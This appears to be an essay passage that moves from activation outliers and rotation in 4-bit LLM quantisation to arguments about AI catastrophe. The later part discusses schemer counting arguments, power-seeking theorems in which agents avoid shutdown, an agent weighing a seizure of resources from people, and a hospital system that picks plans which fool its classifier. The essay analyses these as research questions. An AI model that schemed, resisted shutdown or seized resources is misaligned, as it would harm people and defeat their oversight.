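Without rotation, the grid represents the large entry exactly and rounds the others to zero, so their values are lost. The resulting error is large in the first row but small in the second, where the other entries are close to zero. After a random rotation, the entries look Gaussian in both rows. The largest is about 3.8, each step is about 0.55, and the average squared rounding error is the squared step divided by 12, or 0.025. *Perplexity Ranks Activation Quantisers but Understates What They Remove*, from 2026, measures the same 2.5% for fully rotated inputs. A Hadamard rotation does better in the second row because it gives all the entries nearly the same size, which keeps the largest one small.

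Xiang and Zhang (2024), in *DFRot*, found this pattern in real models. For most tokens, random and Hadamard rotations reduced the error about equally. For tokens with massive activations, random rotations increased it a lot, while Hadamard rotations reduced it only slightly. Real tokens of this kind have several large channels, which is probably one reason Hadamard rotations helped less than in the table.

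Tokens with massive activations are often fewer than one in a thousand, but rounding them can make a model's predictions much worse. Xiang and Zhang measured this with perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts text less well. With 4-bit rounding, LLaMA-2 7B scored 7.96 after a random rotation and 6.27 after a Hadamard rotation. When they kept only the tokens with massive activations in 16 bits, both versions scored 6.17.

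A Hadamard rotation can also fail. *Turning LLM Activations Quantization-Friendly* (Czakó, Kertész and Szénási, 2025) examines part of LLaMA-2 7B where each token has 11,008 activations and there is no normalization just before rounding. In two layers with outliers above 1,000, a Hadamard rotation gave a larger error than no rotation. The paper shows that the largest rotated entry is roughly the sum of the outliers' sizes divided by the square root of the number of channels, plus an ordinary activation. Two outliers of 1,000 and 600 would become entries of about 15.3 where their signs agree and 3.8 where they don't. If ordinary activations are much smaller than the resulting rounding step, they still round to zero, and the large entries now have rounding errors too.

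Their evidence comes from one model and a single sample of 128 tokens. Their remedy is to shrink the outlier channels before rotating and enlarge the matching weights. In *SmoothRot* (2025), this lowered the perplexity of 4-bit LLaMA-2 7B from 8.33 to 7.51, compared with 5.47 at full precision. But when they rounded the weights with a more sophisticated method, perplexity was 6.11 with or without the remedy. According to *OffQ* (2026), 4-bit rounding throughout a model remains unreliable even with the best rotations.

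Part of what makes these tokens extreme doesn't depend on the choice of channels. Before normalization, a token with 4,096 activations of size 1 has a length of 64, while a token with a single activation of 1,000 has a length of at least 1,000, and rotation changes neither length. The choice of metric is also less arbitrary here than it was with flat minima, because the model itself divides by this length.

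### Why those coordinates

The mathematics of the residual stream makes the channels interchangeable, yet outliers keep appearing in the same few, so something must treat the channels differently. Elhage and colleagues first suspected the normalization step, but outliers appeared even when they replaced it with a version that works the same way in any rotated coordinates. To test whether the limited precision of computer arithmetic was responsible, they trained models with random rotations between the residual stream and the blocks. The models learned about as well as before, and the kurtosis in the stream was almost exactly 3. When all blocks shared one rotation, the heavy tails reappeared in the coordinates the blocks used for computing.

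This left the optimizer as the most likely cause. Most language models train with Adam, which keeps a running average of the gradient for each weight and divides it by the square root of a running average of the squared gradient. A weight with small gradients can therefore take steps as large as one with big gradients.

Adam's update depends on the coordinates used for the weights. Suppose two weights have gradients of 3 and 1. On its first step, Adam lowers both by the same amount, say 0.01. If we instead store the weights' sum and difference, each divided by √2, the gradients are about 2.83 and 1.41, and Adam lowers both of these new coordinates by 0.01. This lowers the first original weight by about 0.014 and leaves the second unchanged. Plain gradient descent lowers the original weights in the ratio 3 to 1 in both coordinate systems.

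Elhage and colleagues blamed Adam only provisionally, and mostly by elimination. They said that some mechanism nobody had identified could still be responsible.

In *From Attention to Activation*, Kaul, Ma and colleagues (2025) tested the idea directly. Their optimizer, OrthoAdam, rotates each gradient with a fixed random matrix, does Adam's averaging and dividing in the rotated coordinates, and rotates the resulting step back. They also added 1 to the denominator of the softmax that divides attention among tokens, which lets the shares add up to less than 1. In the standard softmax, the shares must add up to 1 even if no token is relevant, and much of the attention then goes to the first token.

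In a version of GPT-2 with 1.4 billion parameters, the two changes together cut the average kurtosis from 1,657 to 3.1 at the first token and from 352 to 3.0 at all other tokens. Perplexity hardly changed, going from 13.4 to 13.3. Rounding the weights to 4 bits then raised perplexity to about 3,578 in the standard model, but only to 13.6 in the changed model.

The tests on a smaller version of the model separate the causes better. All these models normalize with a single scale for all channels and use the new softmax, except where the table lists a different setup.

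| Training | Kurtosis | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Adam | 140 | 26.6 |
| Gradient descent without momentum, eight times as long | 3.2 | 33.4 |
| OrthoAdam | 3.0 | 26.8 |
| OrthoAdam, standard softmax | 323 | 27.3 |
| OrthoAdam, a separate scale for each channel | 381 | 26.7 |

The first three rows are strong evidence that Adam's choice of coordinates contributes to the outliers, but the last two show that it isn't the only cause. Giving each channel its own scale also treats coordinates individually. The standard softmax seems to bring back mainly the massive activations. According to *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026), these serve as a fixed bias on attention and don't form if the designers supply such a bias explicitly. Sun and colleagues also found that changing the architecture can suppress them without making the model worse at predicting text.

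Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Outlier-Safe Pre-Training for Robust 4-Bit Quantization of Large Language Models*, report an even larger contrast, with excess kurtosis (kurtosis minus 3) of 0.04 in their model and 1,818.56 in standard ones. They replaced Adam with Muon, an optimizer that updates each weight matrix as a whole, but they also changed the normalization and the first layer. *Survey of Optimizers* (2026) cautions that one has to separate the optimizer's effect from the effects of the other changes.

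Low kurtosis doesn't guarantee that a model will stay accurate after rounding. In *Beyond Outliers*, Vlassis, Ashkboos and colleagues (2025) trained models with six optimizers until they reached the same loss, then rounded them to 4 bits. Neither kurtosis nor the ratio of the largest activation to the median predicted the rounded models' accuracy. Among the 760-million-parameter models, Muon gave the lowest ratios but an accuracy of 50.0% after rounding, while Shampoo gave the highest ratios and an accuracy of 59.3%. They explain that these measures describe the error in one layer and don't capture how errors build up across the network.

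### How far the comparison goes

These results suggest that a coordinate matters when some process acts on it separately. Adam scales the step for each weight separately, and the 4-bit grid rounds each activation separately. A rotation changes the effect of such a process only if the process runs in the rotated coordinates. If an engineer rotates the activations after rounding them, the outliers disappear, but the small activations that rounding erased are not recovered.

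The agent's separate controls are an obvious place to look for similar processes in the world, but world states differ from the residual stream in ways that limit the comparison. The residual stream has a fixed number of channels, whereas there is no agreed number of dimensions for a world state. The model's arithmetic also defines how to add two lists of channel values and measure their length, while nothing requires us to divide a world state by its length.

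Outlier channels also differ from cases where optimization sacrifices something the objective omits, because no fixed budget forces one channel up when another goes down. Training with OrthoAdam reaches nearly the same perplexity without the outliers, so they seem to be a byproduct of the training method and the model's design rather than a requirement for low loss. In the computing example, by contrast, every procedure that finds the best plan for drafting leaves no time for checking.

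The harm from outliers in a language model also differs from the harm from extreme conditions in the world, because engineers can often avoid it by rotating the coordinates before they round. People can't choose which features of the world their bodies respond to. If a room is at 60 degrees Celsius and 10% humidity, recording the sum, 70, and the difference, 50, doesn't make it any cooler for the people inside.

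## Does the argument for danger survive without a fixed list of variables?

Changing the numbers we use to describe a hot room doesn't make it bearable, so we can state the worry about optimization in terms of what people could accept, without calling any variable extreme. Let A be the set of world states people could accept, and M the set of feasible states the agent ranks highest. The danger is that M and A have no state in common.

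### The acceptable set

Suppose people in the computing example could accept any plan with at least 15 minutes of checking, so A contains the plans with y ≥ 0.25. An agent that maximizes drafting has a single best plan, an hour of drafting, so M and A share no plans. If we record busy time t instead of checking time, A becomes the set of plans with t − x ≥ 0.25. The best plan, where x and t both equal 1, still isn't in A.

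The same holds for every one-to-one relabeling. Such a relabeling doesn't change which options are best or what people think of them. Since each label belongs to only one state, M and A meet after the relabeling exactly when they met before. The argument doesn't require continuity, a metric or a measure.

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) uses a similar framework to classify the ways a measure can stop tracking the goal it stands for. It treats the goal and the proxy as functions that assign each state a number, and imagines a regulator who permits only states where the proxy reaches some threshold. One category covers cases where states with extreme proxy values differ from the ordinary states in which people observed the proxy working. "Extreme" here describes only the proxy's value, and a strictly increasing rescaling of the proxy moves the threshold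 but permits the same states.

Whether M and A overlap has to be checked for each agent. Suppose people could accept a room between 18 and 24 degrees, and the controller's goal is to make the room as warm as possible. With a 2-kilowatt heater, it can reach only 21 degrees, so M lies inside A, even though the heater is at full power and the window is completely shut. With a 3-kilowatt heater, it can reach 29 degrees, so M lies outside A.

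If several states tie for the top, M can also lie partly inside A, and the outcome depends on how the agent breaks the tie. If the agent can't guarantee an outcome, we can let F contain policies instead of states, and A the policies whose risks people could accept.

Someone still has to decide what belongs in A. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) distinguishes human extinction, the irreversible collapse of civilization, and a permanent loss of human influence over the future, and each corresponds to a different set of states to avoid. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that evidence of severe disruption isn't enough to argue for extinction, because the argument also has to explain why scattered populations would fail to survive or adapt. It is therefore much easier to show that M misses every state people would welcome than to show that it misses every state with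 living people in it.

### Two reasons to expect danger

One reason to expect M to miss A is that people need land, energy and materials, and an agent may be able to use the same resources to raise its score. If taking more of them keeps raising its score until too little is left for people, some unacceptable state will score higher than every acceptable one. The critique *unfalsifiable stories of doom* attributes a thesis of this kind to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, that powerful AIs with alien preferences would kill everyone as a side effect of pursuing those preferences.

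The other reason is rarity. Participants in online debates argue that people survive only while a huge number of parameters, such as the oxygen in the air, the sunlight reaching the ground and the virulence of viruses, stay within narrow bands. An agent that ignores these parameters when choosing an outcome is therefore unlikely to land inside all the bands. This argument assumes that A is a tiny share of the feasible states and that the agent's choice is something like a random draw from them.

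Competition gives the agent a reason to leave A, while rarity implies only that the agent would need luck to stay in A.

### Ten narrow bands

Suppose people can survive only if each of ten parameters, on a scale from 0 to 1, stays between 0.4 and 0.6. If the values are independent and uniform, the probability that all ten are in that range is 0.2¹⁰, or about 1 in 10 million. If the cubes of the values are uniform instead, the probability that a single parameter is in the range is 0.6³ − 0.4³ = 0.152, and the probability that all ten are is about 7 in a billion. The acceptable states are the same, but the second estimate is about 16 times smaller.

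| Distribution of each parameter | One in its band | All ten in their bands |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 20% | 1 in 10 million |
| Uniform after cubing | 15% | 7 in a billion |
| Bell curve around 0.5, standard deviation 0.1 | 68% | 2% |
| Bell curve around 0.5, standard deviation 0.05 | 95% | 63% |

The bell curves also correspond to changes of scale, because a parameter's quantile is always uniformly distributed. By stretching or squeezing the scale around the bands, we can make the acceptable states any share of the total strictly between 0 and 1. For instance, if each band takes up 93.3% of its new scale, the acceptable states make up about half.

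The calculation also assumes that the parameters are independent. Ten thermometers in the same room give ten parameters, but if one reading is in the band, the others are too. The probability that all ten are in the band is then 20%, not 1 in 10 million. Adding parameters lowers the probability only to the extent that the new ones can go wrong separately.

### Random chords

The French mathematician Joseph Bertrand found an example of the same problem in the nineteenth century. An equilateral triangle has its corners on a circle, and a chord, a straight line between two points on the circle, is drawn at random. Bertrand asked how likely the chord is to be longer than a side of the triangle. It is longer exactly when its distance from the center, d, is less than half the radius.

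| How we draw the chord | What is uniform | Probability that it is longer |
|---|---|---|
| Pick two points on the circle and join them | the angle between them, seen from the center | 1/3 |
| Pick a point on a radius and draw the chord at right angles to it | d | 1/2 |
| Pick a point inside the circle as the chord's midpoint | d² | 1/4 |

All three methods can produce the same chords and differ only in which function of d is uniformly distributed. The philosopher Bas van Fraassen imagined a factory that makes cubes with sides of up to, say, one meter. If the side lengths are uniformly distributed, half the cubes have sides shorter than 50 centimeters, but if the volumes are, only an eighth do.

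The post *counting arguments in ai safety*, from May 2026, applies Bertrand's paradox to claims that human-friendly goals make up only a tiny part of the space of possible goals. It argues that "random" means nothing until we know something about how the sampling works. A physical process can supply that information. If someone tosses long straws from a distance onto a small circle on the floor, the distance d from the circle's center to the chord is roughly uniform for the straws that cross the circle, so about half of them make a chord longer than the side of the inscribed equilateral triangle. The argument about AI therefore depends on whether we know enough about the process that produces an AI's goals or outcomes.

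### The dispute over counting arguments

A counting argument infers that something is likely because there are more ways for it to happen. The rarity argument counts outcomes, but the best-known dispute over counting arguments concerns the goals an AI might acquire in training. Joe Carlsmith discusses one such argument in a report on schemers, which are AIs that behave well in training so that they can gain power later. According to this argument, a wide variety of goals would lead an AI to scheme, while an AI that doesn't scheme needs fairly specific goals to earn a high reward. There are therefore "more" possible schemers, so training will probably produce one.

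Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, answer with a parody. Far more functions fit a network's training examples and fail on new ones than fit both, so by the same reasoning, trained networks should almost always fail on new examples, yet real networks do generalize. Belrose and Pope consider a network that learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 examples. There are 100 million possible problems and 19,999 possible sums, so the number of functions that fit every example has more than 430 million digits. The share of these functions that get at least half the remaining problems right is too small for standard mathematical software to compute.

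Belrose and Pope cite an experiment showing that the bad networks exist, too. Researchers deliberately trained networks to get nearly all the training examples right while doing no better than chance on new ones. Ordinary training passes close to such networks but doesn't end at them.

They blame the principle of indifference, which gives every possibility the same probability when we have no reason to favor any of them. A die's six faces are equally likely because people designed it that way. But if we applied the principle to every orientation a die could land in, we would expect it to land on a corner quite often.

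Some commenters objected that the parody should count settings of the weights, not functions. Training adjusts weights, and many settings can compute the same function, so counting settings favors simple functions. For example, suppose a program is 20 bits long. If a rule for addition needs only eight of them, the other 12 can be anything, so 2¹² = 4,096 programs implement the rule. A table of memorized answers that needs all 20 bits has only one program. Such tables could still outnumber the rule's programs if enough of them fit the examples, but the rule has a far better chance than if each function counted once.

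This saves the counting argument by changing the measure, so the conclusion then depends mostly on which measure is chosen. One commenter granted that "you always need some kind of measure", but argued that under every reasonable one, most goals differ from human values. A reader of *counting arguments in ai safety* gives the same reply, arguing that friendly goals take up a tiny share of almost any sample space unless someone builds very specific information into it. The post's author calls this a counting argument about counting arguments, and draws an analogy with evolution. Hardly any of the DNA sequences that would produce an animal at least as intelligent as a mouse would give it legs, yet evolution readily produces intelligent animals with legs.

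The reader's point still has some force. It would be strange to assign a 50% chance to an AI devoting itself to some very specific hobby merely because we don't know how to count goals. The author agrees, and accepts that counting gives some evidence, but less the further the count is from how people actually train these systems. This view is more moderate than Belrose and Pope's, and it seems better. We can learn from a count how much information the selection process has to supply, but not whether the process supplies it.

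Gyges, in *Counting Arguments and AI*, argues that training greatly narrows the range of systems developers are likely to produce. He compares this to evolution. The proteins we use to see red and green are about 96% alike, so evolution could make one by modifying the other. Creationists overlook this kind of modification when they calculate, as they sometimes do, that a working protein is too improbable to arise by chance. AI developers likewise start from existing systems and from data that people produced. Gyges still grants that careless developers could cause a disaster, and objects only to the claim that disaster is nearly certain.

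Another way to defend counting is to adopt the philosopher Michael Huemer's proposal to apply indifference only to the variables that explain the others. Belrose and Pope reply that goals don't qualify, because talk of an AI's goals is just a way to summarize its behavior. Belrose later explained that this was a fallback argument, because the counting argument fails whatever goals are if indifference is invalid. Huemer's rule also requires knowing which variables explain the others, which people often don't know about a complicated system.

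Theorems about power also use counting. Alexander Turner and colleagues shuffled an agent's rewards among the states in a simple model and proved that, in a precise sense, most shufflings favor moves that keep more options open. Shutting down leaves the agent in a single state forever, so most shufflings favor avoiding it. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) replaces the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states that the agent can never leave and where it does something harmless. If Dreamland is large enough, the same theorem implies that most shufflings favor going there.

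In a simplified version, the agent picks one final state, and each state is equally likely to have the highest reward. If there are four states besides shutdown, shutdown is best in one case out of five, or 20% of the time. If we replace shutdown with 20 dream states, one of them is best in 20 cases out of 24, or 83% of the time.

Thorstad concludes that either designers can solve the shutdown problem by offering agents a Dreamland, or capable agents would see that the dream states are much alike and value them similarly. The second is more plausible, but if it is true, the number of states is not good evidence of what an agent would do, just as it wasn't for the extra states in the railway log.

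### What physics and biology can settle

There are physical reasons to prefer some descriptions. The air at the summit of Mount Everest is about 21% oxygen, as it is at sea level, but its pressure is about a third as high, and few climbers can survive there for long without bottled oxygen. This is because the amount of oxygen people absorb depends on its partial pressure, not its percentage of the air. Changing the scale we use doesn't change how much oxygen a person needs. The edge of A is therefore a matter of fact, at least for survival, and we can find it by experiment.

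Classical mechanics also provides a measure, which is volume in the space of a system's possible states, each given by the positions and momenta of its particles. By Liouville's theorem, a set of states keeps the same volume as the states change over time. Coordinate changes that preserve the form of the equations of motion also preserve this volume. By this measure, the chance that 100 gas molecules are all in the left half of their box is 2⁻¹⁰⁰, less than 1 in 10³⁰. Arrangements of matter that include living people are even rarer.

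Arrangements that include paperclips, factories or the computer running the agent also take up a tiny share of the volume, so an agent that can bring about any of these is already very good at reaching such states. A's small share shows that people wouldn't survive if something scrambled the Earth at random, but not whether the states an agent aims for include people.

Knowing what people can tolerate is more useful when we also know what the agent would do, because we can then predict the outcome without a measure over possible Earths. The Earth absorbs about 120,000 terawatts of sunlight, while people use about 20 terawatts. If an agent's fusion plants and machines released another 120,000 terawatts of heat, the planet would have to radiate twice as much energy. Radiated power rises with the fourth power of absolute temperature, so if the atmosphere otherwise stayed the same, the average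 surface temperature would rise from about 15°C to about 69°C.

An agent that runs a single factory, by contrast, would leave the planet's temperature and oxygen almost unchanged. An agent that disregards a parameter may leave it alone rather than set it at random. If the agent's work disturbs only two of the ten parameters, the chance of staying in A is 4%, even if those two values are uniformly random.

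A version of the rarity argument holds on every scale. Suppose the agent's work leaves each of the ten parameters with at most an even chance of staying in its band, whatever happens to the others. Then the chance that all ten stay in their bands is at most 1 in 1,024. Justifying that assumption would require studying the agent's effects on the world. The size of those effects depends on how much the agent gains by expanding, which is the subject of the competition argument.

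### How far does the competition go?

The competition argument doesn't need a measure. If the agent has a best state, M and A share no states exactly when some feasible state scores higher than every acceptable one. This condition only compares scores, so it doesn't depend on labels.

It also requires less than the trade-off condition, because the agent only has to keep gaining up to the edge of A, not to the end of a variable's range. Suppose the drafting agent gets no credit for drafting beyond a certain cap, and people still need at least 15 minutes of checking.

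| Cap on rewarded drafting | Best plans | Do any of them leave enough time for checking? |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60 minutes of drafting | no |
| 48 minutes | 48 to 60 minutes of drafting | no |
| 42 minutes | 42 to 60 minutes of drafting | yes, some of those with 42 to 45 minutes |

With a cap of 48 minutes, one of the best plans is 48 minutes of drafting and 12 of checking. Neither number is at an end of its range, but people can't accept the plan. With a cap of 42 minutes, some of the best plans are acceptable, but a slight preference for saving electricity would break the tie in favor of 42 minutes of drafting and no checking, which is also unacceptable.

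Thorstad objects that wanting resources is different from wanting them to a catastrophic degree. Most people want money, fewer would rob a bank to get it, and hardly anyone tries to rule the world. People hold back partly because they expect to fail, and partly because they care about other people, fairness and the law. A misaligned agent might have only a trivial flaw, such as valuing green tea slightly too much. For the argument to work, the agent must either object far too weakly to disempowering people, or value something else so much that the amount it could get outweighs that objection.

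An agent that could capture all of the sun's output would need very little concern for people to leave them their sunlight. The Earth receives about one part in two billion of that output, so if the agent's score is proportional to the energy it captures, leaving the Earth's sunlight alone would lower its score by the same fraction. An agent with no concern for people would still take the sunlight, but one that valued their survival even slightly more than that loss would leave it. An agent still confined to the Earth would give up a much larger share of its resources by sparing people, so it would need to care more.

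Another objection is that an agent's goals might be bounded. A goal that stops rewarding resources at some point, like the cap on drafting, can remove the conflict if the cap is low enough, though the agent may still want spare resources to make sure it reaches its target. But a bounded score can also keep rising toward a limit it never reaches. If q is the quantity of resources, the score q/(1 + q) always stays below 1 but ranks quantities in the same order as q, so M is the same for both scores when outcomes are certain.

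The limit matters once there is risk. Suppose an agent has 9 units of resources and could try to seize 90 more from people, but would lose everything if it failed. An agent whose score equals its resources, q, compares 9 with 99 times the probability of success, so it tries if that probability is above about 9%. An agent whose score is q/(1 + q) compares 0.9 with 0.99 times the probability, so it tries only if the probability is above about 91%. No relabeling of the states removes this difference, because the two agents accept different gambles. People's ability to resist would therefore deter the second agent much more than the first, until the second agent became powerful enough to be nearly certain of winning.

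*Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) considers the objections that AI systems need not gather extreme power and that trying to disempower people has costs as well as benefits. It replies that many open-ended goals benefit more from massive resources than from moderate ones, and calls the argument credible, though not yet established. Thorstad cites work by Dmitri Gallow on another cost of disempowering people. An agent that wants to keep its options open might lose some, because it would have fewer agents to interact with. Uncertainty about hidden dangers could also make an agent cautious, but an agent that keeps gaining from resources has a reason to expand once it has checked for those dangers.

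These replies show that an agent with an open-ended goal and little concern for people would be dangerous if it could defeat them. How likely training is to produce such an agent is a separate question, which does require probabilities for different goals. Thorstad told the language model GPT-4o to imagine being a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, then asked if it would give everyone tumors to speed up research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons, which is evidence that such models understand what people would object to, but weaker evidence about how a more capable system would act if it could carry out such a plan.

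Experiments on trained agents give more direct evidence. Thorstad also describes an agent that trained where trees were plentiful, learned to chop them down as fast as possible, and then deforested new environments. A commenter on Belrose and Pope brought up a game-playing agent that had trained on levels where a coin was always at the right-hand edge. It learned to go right instead of looking for the coin, and moving the coin in a couple of percent of the training levels fixed this. Both agents were far simpler than the systems people worry about, so it is unclear how well either result applies to those systems.

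M can also miss A without any contest over resources. Belrose and Pope imagine a hospital system that generates many treatment plans and picks the one that a classifier rates least likely to lead to a malpractice lawsuit. They argue that searching through more plans would turn up ones that fool the classifier, such as having the staff clean the operating room constantly and never operate, but wouldn't lead the system to blackmail the hospital's managers. They offer this as a reason to doubt that such a system would scheme, but a patient who needed surgery would still find the plan unacceptable.
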